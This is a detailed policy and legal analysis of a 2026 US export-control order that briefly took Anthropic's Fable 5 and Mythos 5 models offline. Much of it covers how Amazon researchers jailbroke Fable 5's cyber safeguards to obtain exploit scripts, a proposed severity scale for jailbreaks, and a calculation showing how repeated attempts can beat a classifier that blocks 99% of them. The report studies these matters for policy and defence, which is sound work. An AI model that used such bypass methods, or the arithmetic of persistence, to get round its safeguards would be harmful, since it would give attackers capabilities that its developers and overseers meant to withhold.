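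Congress has been considering a House bill, the *Remote Access Security Act*, that would let Commerce regulate this kind of access. The bill would add "remote access" to ECRA as a separate category alongside exports. It defines the term as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's physical location, if the commerce secretary finds that such use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. This would cover both the developer in Chicago and the one in Toronto, provided the server was somewhere else.

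According to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, the House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and it is pending before the Senate Banking Committee. Senator David McCormick's companion bill went to the same committee in December 2025, according to wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act*. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

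Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein read the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought Commerce lacked this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency may already have, and one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. Even if the bill became law, the government would still have to show that a hosted model is an item subject to export law.

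### The case for the order

One argument for treating access as an export is based on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, copy its models' abilities this way. On this view, much of what makes the weights valuable can leave the country through the answers even if the weights stay on an American server, so a rule that covers only files misses the transfer.

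Distillation is a real danger, but it is a poor account of what happened to most users. It takes a massive number of questions, and the Canadian developer asked only one. The Harvard essay points out that the regulations already allow a similar risk with object code. Distillation would also be a reason to act against every frontier model sold abroad, but Commerce restricted only two models from one company.

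Rozenshtein offers a more promising theory, in which the controlled item is the model's answer. Suppose Fable 5 gives a foreign user working instructions for breaking into a network. If the rules cover the software for such an attack, and the instructions are information "necessary" to develop or use it, then the instructions arguably count as technology under those rules. Anthropic would have sent them abroad, or released them in a written exchange, and it would not matter that the weights never moved. BIS's 2014 remark about a possible "export of technology" is consistent with this theory. The theory also matches officials' concern, which was that the model would help people hack, not that it would be stolen.

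But it covers far less than the order did. Lutnick restricted whole models and did not identify the controlled items that their answers might help someone build. Most answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks, and the harmful ones did not yet exist when he signed the letter. The Harvard essay therefore compares the harmful answers to the "potential access" that BIS had said was not a release. Mayer Brown notes another obstacle, which is that the regulations use "required" where Congress wrote "necessary". An exploit that a user could easily get from another public model may be useful to an attacker without being required.

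Rozenshtein recognises that a total ban covers more than the dangerous answers. He argues that the government would have to defend it as a precaution, on the grounds that the ban had to cover all answers because Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous ones. The legal case would then depend on how well the filters worked, which Anthropic and the government disputed. Writing on 15 June, before the text of the letter was public, Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face but thought it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export.

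### What a court could do about it

The government's strongest protection may be procedural. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets people challenge an agency's decision in court as arbitrary or unlawful. But Congress exempted Commerce's functions under ECRA from that act's rules on public comment and judicial review in section 4821 of the U.S. Code.

A challenger can still argue that an agency has acted entirely outside its powers, but the test is hard to meet. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered a Chinese textile company's attempt to get off a Commerce blacklist. According to Judge Katsas's (2022) opinion for the court, the company argued that ECRA did not allow Commerce to restrict exports to firms over human-rights violations. Under the test summarised in Justia's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022), the agency must,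 among other things, have plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". The court found that the company was unlikely to succeed.

Under that test, a challenger could not defeat the June order merely by offering a better reading of "export". It would do better to point to an express prohibition, such as section 4817, under which Commerce "may not control" technology covered by the sanctions law's exceptions. The argument about informational materials may therefore fit the test better than the argument about cloud computing.

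The Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024) helps challengers less than it might seem. It ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025) warns that this is a particular risk for BIS, which relies heavily on broad terms such as "national security". But the court based its decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, from which ECRA exempts Commerce. Judges may still read the export statute for themselves, though within the narrow test from the textile case.

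Judges have treated national security claims very differently in Anthropic's separate fight with the Pentagon. In late August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She called the government's record "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). In September, a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way in a parallel case, holding that national security justified the Pentagon in excluding Claude from its supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and it was still pending in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department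 of War*, 2026). Neither case involved export law, but the D.C. Circuit also hears appeals from the court where an Anthropic customer challenged the June order.

That customer is Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. It sued on 23 June. Its position closely matches the example of the Canadian developer, since its development team includes Canadians working in Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), which also reports that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion asked the court to set the order aside, planned to seek a preliminary injunction, and raised the informational-materials argument. It also argued that the order exceeded ECRA, the sanctions statute and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic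 customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic, which had received the order and was negotiating its removal, did not join the suit.

Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, one week after Legion sued. No ruling has been reported since, either on whether the order was legal or on whether the withdrawal made the suit moot. The government has a good argument for dismissal, because Legion had asked the court to end a restriction that is no longer in force, and a federal court normally can't decide a case once there is nothing left for it to order.

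Legion could reply that courts sometimes continue with a case when a defendant has voluntarily stopped the disputed conduct but could easily resume it. Courts also make an exception for actions that are too short to review in time and likely to affect the same plaintiff again, and the controls lasted only 18 days, which is too short for almost any lawsuit. Lutnick still described access as an export or deemed export in the letter of 26 June that partly reopened Mythos 5, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). But Legion would have to show a real prospect of losing a model it depends on, not just that Commerce might one day restrict some model, and that is difficult to prove after the withdrawal.

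### The questions from Congress

Four House members, two from each party, put many of the same questions to Lutnick directly. Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu sent him twelve questions on 18 June and asked for answers by 26 June. In the letter from Liccardo's office, they asked which laws the department relied on, what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk, and who had done the technical testing. They also asked whether other models, including ones with published weights, had the same capability and remained on sale, what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and who would decide.

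One of the members' questions was whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology. They cited the wrong paragraph of section 4817, but the section does contain the requirement they described. Kessler answered the part about interagency review in testimony in July, but did not explain how Commerce could then rely on section 4817 at all.

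### Other legal routes

Commerce could have published a rule instead of sending a letter. Mayer Brown suggests classification 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, which BIS could use after identifying the technical features of a model that cause concern. Every developer would then know the threshold, and the same rule would apply to Anthropic and its competitors. That would have addressed several of the House members' complaints. But a rule would have taken longer to issue than the letter, and it would not have changed the definition of an export, so it would still be doubtful whether remote use of a listed model on an American server counts as one.

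The Biden administration added an entry for model weights to the control list in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration, which called those controls a burden on American innovation, announced that May that it would rescind the rule and stopped enforcing it. When it later wanted to restrict Fable 5, it had no ready-made classification to use.

Sanctions law deals with remote services more directly. The Treasury Department runs sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers financial transactions and property dealings as well as exports. Its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, so Treasury wouldn't have to argue that a model had crossed a border. The government could use sanctions against users in Russia much more easily than against a customer in Canada. But the Berman Amendment applies in full, and Treasury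 has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter. The Harvard essay also finds a 2019 executive order on foreign threats to American information technology a poor fit, because the order targets imports and requires officials to identify particular adversaries.

BIS's own regulations offer another possibility. *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) extended licence requirements to certain activities by Americans in support of foreign military intelligence. These rules apply to conduct, so the government need not show that any item moved. BIS had similarly warned in its 2009 cloud opinion that a provider could need a licence if it knew its service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work, even though the service was not an export.

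On that basis, Commerce could have told Anthropic to deny Chinese and Russian military intelligence access to its models, and it would not have had to stretch the meaning of "export" as far. Commerce would have had no comparable reason to cut off a developer in Toronto, and Anthropic might have been able to keep Fable 5 online while it improved its checks on users.

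## How serious was the jailbreak, and who should judge?

Under any of these legal routes, someone in government would have had to decide that Fable 5 was dangerous enough to restrict. In June that decision appears to have been based mainly on one finding by researchers at Amazon. Anthropic called the finding routine defensive work, while the White House saw it as a way to gain access to a cyberweapon.

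### What Amazon's researchers found

Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws, read the researchers' report at Anthropic's request. According to her account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and a weaker Claude model, Opus. They used open-source software with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review, but the researchers got past the refusal and turned the model's output into test scripts through several manual steps.

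Every flaw in the test was therefore already known. The researchers showed that Fable 5 would do a task it had just refused, but not whether the same approach would uncover a flaw as hard to find as the old OpenBSD one that Mythos Preview had found.

Anthropic repeated the tasks with other models and reported on 30 June that many less capable ones could find the same flaws, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tried could also reproduce the report's single exploit demonstration. The eight it listed were those three, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the Claude models Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, which is small and cheap.

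Anthropic reported only that these models could do the tasks. It did not say how often they succeeded, how many attempts they needed or how much a person had to help. A model that finds a flaw on the first try is much more useful to an attacker than one that needs fifty.

The outside evidence supports Anthropic, but there is little of it. Moussouris appears to be the only outside expert who has read the report, and she concluded that the models had done just what defenders need. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

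The security experts who wrote to Lutnick in June also argued that other models had the same abilities. They called Mythos-class models good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report. Their letter is informed opinion about models they use every day, and it does not independently confirm Anthropic's results.

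According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's researchers described the method as a way to get past the safeguards and obtain information that could help in a cyberattack. The company has said little else about it. On the eve of Fable 5's return, Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud unit, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the guardrails' most important purpose was to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research". She wrote that with the strengthened guardrails, adversaries gained no significant new capabilities, and pointed out that the fallback model, Opus 4.8, was already public. Amazon was thus also judging the risk by what attackers could get elsewhere. Herzog did not say how serious her colleagues' finding had been.

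Officials were much more alarmed. Sources told Axios that Amazon had accessed "portions" of Mythos that threatened national security. David Sacks said that Amazon had got past the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's hacking abilities. He argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). But no official is known to have published a technical analysis showing that the method produced anything only Mythos could do. The government's best evidence is the NSA's reported conclusion about the guardrails, and there is no public account of how the agency reached it.

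### From the safety margin to a universal jailbreak

Anthropic's claim that the bypass was minor depends on what its classifiers are supposed to block. In early July, Anthropic published a list that sorts security requests into four groups:

- Prohibited use includes ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems.
- High-risk dual use covers work that both criminals and professional testers do, such as breaking into a network or writing an exploit.
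- Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other models can already find.
- Benign use includes debugging and fixing known flaws.

Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block all prohibited or high-risk requests. It also has them block many low-risk requests and some benign ones, because classifiers make mistakes near their boundary and Anthropic would rather block a harmless request than miss a dangerous one. Anthropic calls this the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to the experts' letter, security workers were joking about the refusals on launch day.

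Some jailbreaks reach only the safety margin, where the model gives an answer that the classifiers should have blocked but that is very unlikely to cause harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak goes beyond the margin and unlocks one dangerous behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. As of 30 June, Anthropic considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 minor and said that nobody had found a universal one.

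Part of the Amazon finding falls outside the margin. Anthropic treats finding a flaw as high-risk only if other widely available models can't easily find it, so by its own test results, most of what Amazon obtained was low-risk. But Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk without that exception, and says it blocks automatic exploit generation. The single exploit demonstration looks like a small breach of that rule.

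Anthropic responds that the whole exercise was routine defensive work, and Moussouris likewise describes scripts for checking that a patch works. But a script that checks a patch can also be used to attack an unpatched machine. Outsiders can't judge how useful the code was to an attacker without seeing it, and Amazon's report is not public.

The word "jailbreak" was itself disputed. Moussouris denied that Amazon had bypassed the guardrails, while Anthropic conceded a bypass and called it a "borderline case". When a different researcher said he had jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. An intrusion into the safety margin would not meet that definition, but Anthropic counted such intrusions as minor jailbreaks in its 30 June post.

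Herrera and Nolan report that officials demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass. No leading developer claims to have such guardrails. Anthropic had said as much at launch, and OpenAI has made similar statements, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026). People can phrase the same request in endless ways, so a filter that catches some phrasings will miss others. The same article reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, has proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt.

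Vassilev's proof does not show how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find or how much damage they would do. A government that insisted on perfect resistance to jailbreaks would have to ban every capable model. If it accepts less, it needs a way to tell a small failure from a large one.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic has proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The CJS scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

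| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models give the attacker the same result | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt works on the first or second try |
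| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is public or very easy to find |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, and ease of weaponization concerns skill at prompting. If a jailbreak produces many answers but only an expert can pick out the few that work, the assessor lowers the capability gain score, because the attacker still needs expertise.

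The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. But if the score for capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is.

Assessors may raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it. They might raise it because the developer has no quick fix, or because an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another one. They can also raise it because of a single output, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in software that much of the world uses, even if the technique behind it is narrow and unreliable.

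*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from Anthropic that cover the whole range of ratings. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack as CJS-4, and a database attack of the sort found in common tutorials as CJS-0.

Another of the examples shows how a rating can change over time. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software, became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model just before then and got it to find the flaw, they would have gained a great deal, because no other tool could have found it. If a jailbroken model found Log4Shell today, the finding would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and the attacker would gain nothing.

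### Two scores for one finding

Applied to the Amazon finding, the scale gives opposite results depending on whose account the assessor accepts.

| Axis | On Anthropic's evidence | On the government's fears |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, since weaker models do the same | High, since the user reaches abilities that only Mythos has |
| Breadth | Not counted | High, if the method works on harder targets |
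| Ease of weaponization | Not counted | Moderate or high |
| Discoverability | Not counted | High |
| Likely level | CJS-0 | CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

The two sides have little reason to disagree about how easy the jailbreak was to use or discover. Fortune (2026) called the technique simple, although Moussouris mentions several manual steps between the model's answer and a working script. The dispute itself made the jailbreak easier to obtain, because press reports described it within days of the order and anyone could have learned it from them.

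They disagree about capability gain, which also largely determines how to judge breadth. If the method exposes only flaws that any good model can find, it doesn't matter how many kinds of flaw it works on, but if it unlocks Mythos's full abilities, it is both powerful and broad.

A small disagreement about capability gain can also change the result a great deal, because a score of zero ends the scoring. If an assessor decides that Fable 5 found the flaws somewhat faster or more reliably than GPT-5.5 and gives capability gain the lowest score above zero, the high scores for ease and discoverability count in full, and the total could put the finding well above CJS-0. Anthropic's statement that weaker models "could" find the same flaws is therefore too imprecise for its own scale, because the assessor would need success rates.

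The draft also leaves unclear whether the power to raise a level applies to a finding assessed at level zero. If it does, officials could have accepted Anthropic's replication and still argued for a higher level. The draft lists the lack of a quick fix as a reason to raise a level, and Moussouris believes that nobody can remove the behaviour without making the model worse at repairing code. Officials could have cited her view to support a higher level, though she would surely object, since she thinks the behaviour is harmless.

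### Is comparison with other models the right test?

The argument for comparing Fable 5 with other models is that restricting it keeps a capability from attackers only if they can't easily get that capability elsewhere. If an attacker can find the same flaws with Kimi K2.7, withdrawing Fable 5 does not protect the software, and the people who were using Fable 5 to repair it lose a tool. Anthropic's tests support this argument for the flaws in Amazon's report. The government has three reasonable objections.

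Anthropic chose the models for comparison, ran the tests and decided what counted as the same result. A developer that wants to keep its product on sale has an incentive to choose a comparison that makes the jailbreak look less serious. Anthropic named the public models it used, including a competitor's, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests, but hardly anyone has the report. A government testing centre such as CAISI could remedy this by running the comparison itself and publishing success rates. CAISI did test Fable 5's old and new safeguards before the model returned, but testing safeguards is different from measuring how much a particular jailbreak adds.

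The baseline also rises with every release. Once several companies sell models that can find a certain kind of flaw, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in the next model scores zero. Several of the models Anthropic used for comparison were its own, so a company's earlier releases can make jailbreaks of its later ones seem less serious. Even if each release adds little, the total capability available to attackers keeps growing. Similar reasoning lies behind clauses in some safety frameworks that let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a comparable model without them.

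Defenders of the comparison can reply that this growth is real but that withdrawing one model does not reverse it. That is a good argument against the order of 12 June, which left all other models on sale, but a weaker one against a rule that applies to every developer before release, because such a rule could slow the rise of the baseline.

The most serious objection is that one harmless breach may be a sign of dangerous ones. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz illustrates this with a bear that gets out of its cage and eats two flowers. The bear did no harm this time, but it still got out. He accepts this reasoning for many AI safety incidents but rejects it here because he thinks Fable 5 was working as intended.

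Officials seem to have reasoned along the same lines as the bear argument. Derek Johnson's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's findings convinced them that jailbreaks exposing the model's dangerous abilities were coming soon. An administration official also told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On that view, it doesn't matter that GPT-5.5 can find the same flaws, because jailbreaking it would expose nothing worse. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had already produced, while the government was concerned with what the model might produce next.

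Anthropic replies that the classifier has a safety margin, meaning it blocks some harmless requests so that a user who gets just past its edge is still far from anything dangerous. This is a sound design, but it doesn't show how far a given jailbreak method can go. The classifier missed a type of request that Anthropic wanted it to catch, and testing is needed to find out whether it would miss worse ones.

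Mowshowitz proposes a suitable test, using valuable real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who doesn't know where the flaw is would attack the software using Fable 5 and Amazon's method, while others would try with the weaker models. If the person using Fable 5 did better, the method would have released some of the capability Anthropic meant to withhold. Amazon's test could not show this because it used known and planted flaws, and Anthropic's published replication used the same ones.

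A failed attempt would not prove that no other method works, but it would give direct evidence on the point in dispute. Several security companies had access to Mythos and could have supplied the software, so the test might have taken only days. Neither side has reported running it. Without it, Anthropic has the better evidence about what Amazon's method produced, but the government's fear about what else the method might produce remains untested.

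### Who sets the score, and what follows from it

A source familiar with the administration's thinking complained to Axios that Anthropic's position from the start had been "this is not a real issue". The company's side denies that it refused to act. Anthropic may well have been right about the finding, but officials had little reason to take its word, because it stood to lose its best product if it was wrong.

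The scale does not remove that conflict of interest, because Anthropic is drafting it with companies that build or sell such models. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors running their own system for rating software flaws, and proposes giving the work to an independent industry body such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks. OWASP already has a draft AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers problems such as poisoned training data as well as jailbreaks. The article's author is a founding member of that project and so has a stake in the proposal, but the other founding members include people from NIST, the NSA, Amazon's cloud unit and Anthropic.

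A different scale can also rank jailbreaks differently. 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for reporting AI jailbreaks, bases 25% of its score on the share of vendors affected and 15% on the share of models, according to its *Jailbreak Evaluation*. Whether the technique works for other subjects and the quality of the output count for 30% each. The formula has no term for what an attacker could do without the jailbreak, so a technique that works everywhere but unlocks only tutorial material could score highly with 0DIN and still be rated CJS-0.

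Even a fair score would leave out much of what a government needs to know. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can act on a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. CVSS scores are similarly incomplete. For years US federal agencies used them to set repair deadlines, even though the scores do not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach it. The government has since replaced that approach with one that considers such circumstances.

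The scale also doesn't measure how much a fix harms legitimate users. To stop Amazon's method, Anthropic added a classifier that flags more harmless coding requests. Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that defenders do routine coding and debugging every day, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. A company can respond to a CJS-0 finding with a fix that hurts defenders more than the finding helped attackers, and the score would not reflect that. Developers also still choose how large a safety margin to set. Anthropic later adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier to block far fewer benign requests, and any prompt it now allows no longer counts as a bypass.

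The published draft's largest omission is a threshold for government action. In mid-June, Anthropic and the White House were discussing common benchmarks to guide when the government should step in, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and the White House move from standoff* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. Anthropic promises in the draft to begin preliminary countermeasures immediately once it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, but that promise binds only Anthropic. Officials could agree that a jailbreak is CJS-2 and still disagree about whether to call the company, restrict one feature or take the model offline.

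Those decisions involve technical severity, but also how much disruption to accept and who should bear it. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, told CyberScoop that Congress should create a statutory framework for testing and approving frontier models. Such a law could name an independent assessor and tie each severity level to a response. As of late November 2026, Anthropic's website still described the scale as an early draft, and no government is known to have adopted it.

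## How access was negotiated back

Anthropic and the Commerce Department ended the shutdown in 18 days without agreeing on how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic added a classifier and made promises about future models. In return, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let more than a hundred American organisations use Mythos 5 again, then withdrew the controls on both models.

### The first talks

Anthropic held many online meetings with officials about specific security issues before its technical staff went to the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, according to a Bloomberg report in China Daily's *Anthropic holds talks with US in bid to lift curbs* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was one of the main negotiators, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026).

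Neither side announced a concession that Monday, and both models stayed offline. Officials wanted Anthropic to fix its guardrails, but it was unclear what would count as a fix. Ayham Boucher, who directs AI strategy at Cornell University, told Bloomberg that the demand oversimplified the problem, because jailbreak resistance "is not like patching a normal software bug".

The two sides also distrusted each other. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an administration official said Anthropic's unwillingness to address the government's concerns had damaged the relationship. According to Axios, the company had made things worse by dismissing Amazon's report in a blog post and enlisting a cybersecurity expert whom the administration considered a "radical Democrat".

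Anthropic soon became more conciliatory. A brief report by GMT8 Press (2026), based on unnamed sources, says that by Thursday 18 June its executives had sent Lutnick a proposal to cooperate more closely and work faster on security risks. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that co-founder Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials. Amodei stayed in the background, which reduced friction. Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns.

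### The letter of 26 June

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic could again provide Mythos 5 without a licence to "certain trusted partners", which he listed in an annex. The partners' foreign employees could use it too, and Anthropic's foreign staff could work on it again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported more than 100 approved institutions, all American and some of them government agencies.

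Lutnick said Anthropic had made "significant progress" in addressing the risks and had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He did not describe the progress, and Axios reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the concerns.

Fable 5 was still offline for everyone, and Project Glasswing's partners outside the United States were still shut out of Mythos. About 200 firms had had access to Mythos through the project earlier in the month, according to Wingrove and Metz. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

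Mythos 5 came back first, even though it lacks Fable 5's hacking safeguards and the dispute had begun with a bypass of those safeguards. Officials could rely on knowing Mythos 5's users, because there were only a hundred or so organisations to examine. They could not examine the hundreds of millions of people with access to Fable 5, so they had to rely on that model's classifiers.

The annex also made access depend on a person's employer instead of their nationality. A Canadian engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5, while an American at an unapproved one still could not. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sees a broader shift from controlling technology, such as model weights, to controlling who may use a capability and for what purpose. He warns that this makes developers the gatekeepers, although their commercial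 interests may differ from the public's.

### The letter of 30 June

Fable 5 needed further approval. On 27 June Axios reported that the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet agreed to its return, although other agencies had concluded that it was safe. The Pentagon, which Anthropic was suing at the time, therefore had a say in whether Anthropic could resume selling its best public model.

Three days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Frenkel and Swanson of The New York Times, who viewed the letter, report that he listed three things Anthropic had agreed to do:

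- detect and address security risks proactively
- work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models
- inform the government of malicious activity

Commerce could revisit the decision if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Before the shutdown, Anthropic had offered it to several groups of paying subscribers at no extra cost until 22 June. When it returned, those subscribers could use up to half of their weekly usage allowance on it until 7 July, after which they would need to buy credits.

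Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Lutnick's letter had removed the licence requirement for every customer, but Anthropic restored the model only to the American organisations approved on 26 June. It said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners in the United States and abroad. The restriction on those partners continued as an informal arrangement after the legal requirement had ended.

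### The new classifier

For the technical part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a safety classifier, in consultation with the government, to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Requests it blocks go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, as with Fable 5's other classifiers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

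Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both Anthropic's old safeguards and its new ones. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The company did not publish the number of attempts, the success rates or the methods, so outsiders have only its own favourable summary. But CAISI belongs to the department that had imposed the order, and it would have had an obvious reason to object if the summary were false.

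CAISI's reported opinion of the old safeguards is awkward for the government, because those safeguards were in place on 12 June, when officials decided that Fable 5 was too dangerous to leave online. CAISI's researchers may have thought the safeguards were strong overall despite the gap that Amazon found, but then the gap was a weak reason for a worldwide restriction.

Blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8, one of the models that reproduced Amazon's results in Anthropic's tests, so an attacker may still get much the same answer. The classifier is more useful if the technique could also draw out abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, as officials feared it could.

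The new classifier wrongly blocks more requests from legitimate users, and Anthropic did not say how many more. Even before the change, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* described Fable 5's filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. If a programmer sends 200 harmless requests a day and the new classifier wrongly flags an extra 1% of them, Opus 4.8 will answer two more of them each day. That is a nuisance for one person, but a large company would have many more such requests.

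### Illustrative calculation: one attempt and many

A 99% block rate gives nearly complete protection against a single attempt, but an attacker can try again. If the classifier blocks each attempt independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − *p*ⁿ.

| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success if 99% are blocked | Chance of at least one success if 99.9% are blocked |
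|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39% |

At a block rate of exactly 99%, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. Anthropic's "over 99%" could describe either column, but the chance of success after a hundred attempts differs greatly between them.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is roughly true if each rewording of the request gives the attacker a fresh chance. If the classifier always returns the same result for the same kind of request, the chance of success after 500 attempts is still 1%. But an attacker who found a request that worked could reuse it until Anthropic noticed.

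Anthropic did not define a "case", and the published figure is consistent with two readings. If a case is a single prompt, the table applies to a patient attacker. If it is a long session in which a skilled tester kept trying new wordings, fewer than one such session in a hundred succeeded, which is a far better result.

An attack that needs three separate answers, each with a 1% chance of getting past the classifier, would succeed once in a million tries. Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse in the traffic it stores, so it should notice hundreds of blocked requests from one account. But the 99% figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported, and an attacker could use a different one.

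### What Anthropic promised and who can enforce it

In its announcement of 30 June, Anthropic set out four commitments that went into more detail than Lutnick's three conditions. They overlap only partly.

| Commitment | What Anthropic said it would do | Closest condition in Lutnick's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Let government testers examine important new models and their safeguards before broad release, with help from Anthropic staff | Work on protocols and standards for future models |
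| Information sharing | Report significant jailbreaks and misuse quickly, share new safeguards for testing, and provide threat reports before publication | Address security risks and report malicious activity |
| Joint research | Set up dedicated teams and provide computing power for government testing and research | None |
| Common standard | Help to develop a voluntary security and evaluation standard for all frontier developers | Work on protocols and standards |

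Only the Commerce Department has an evident way to enforce the commitments, which is to require a licence again. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that their specific terms remain undisclosed. Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and did not promise Anthropic notice, a hearing or an appeal. The letter gave Anthropic's customers no rights and did not set a common rule for its competitors to follow.

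The threat is also out of proportion to most of the promises. Commerce could hardly take Fable 5 offline worldwide because Anthropic sent a threat report late, so small breaches may have no consequences. A serious breach might, but Commerce would again have to rely on the disputed reading of "export" it used in June. Lutnick also reserved the right to act if circumstances changed, so the department does not need to show that Anthropic broke a promise.

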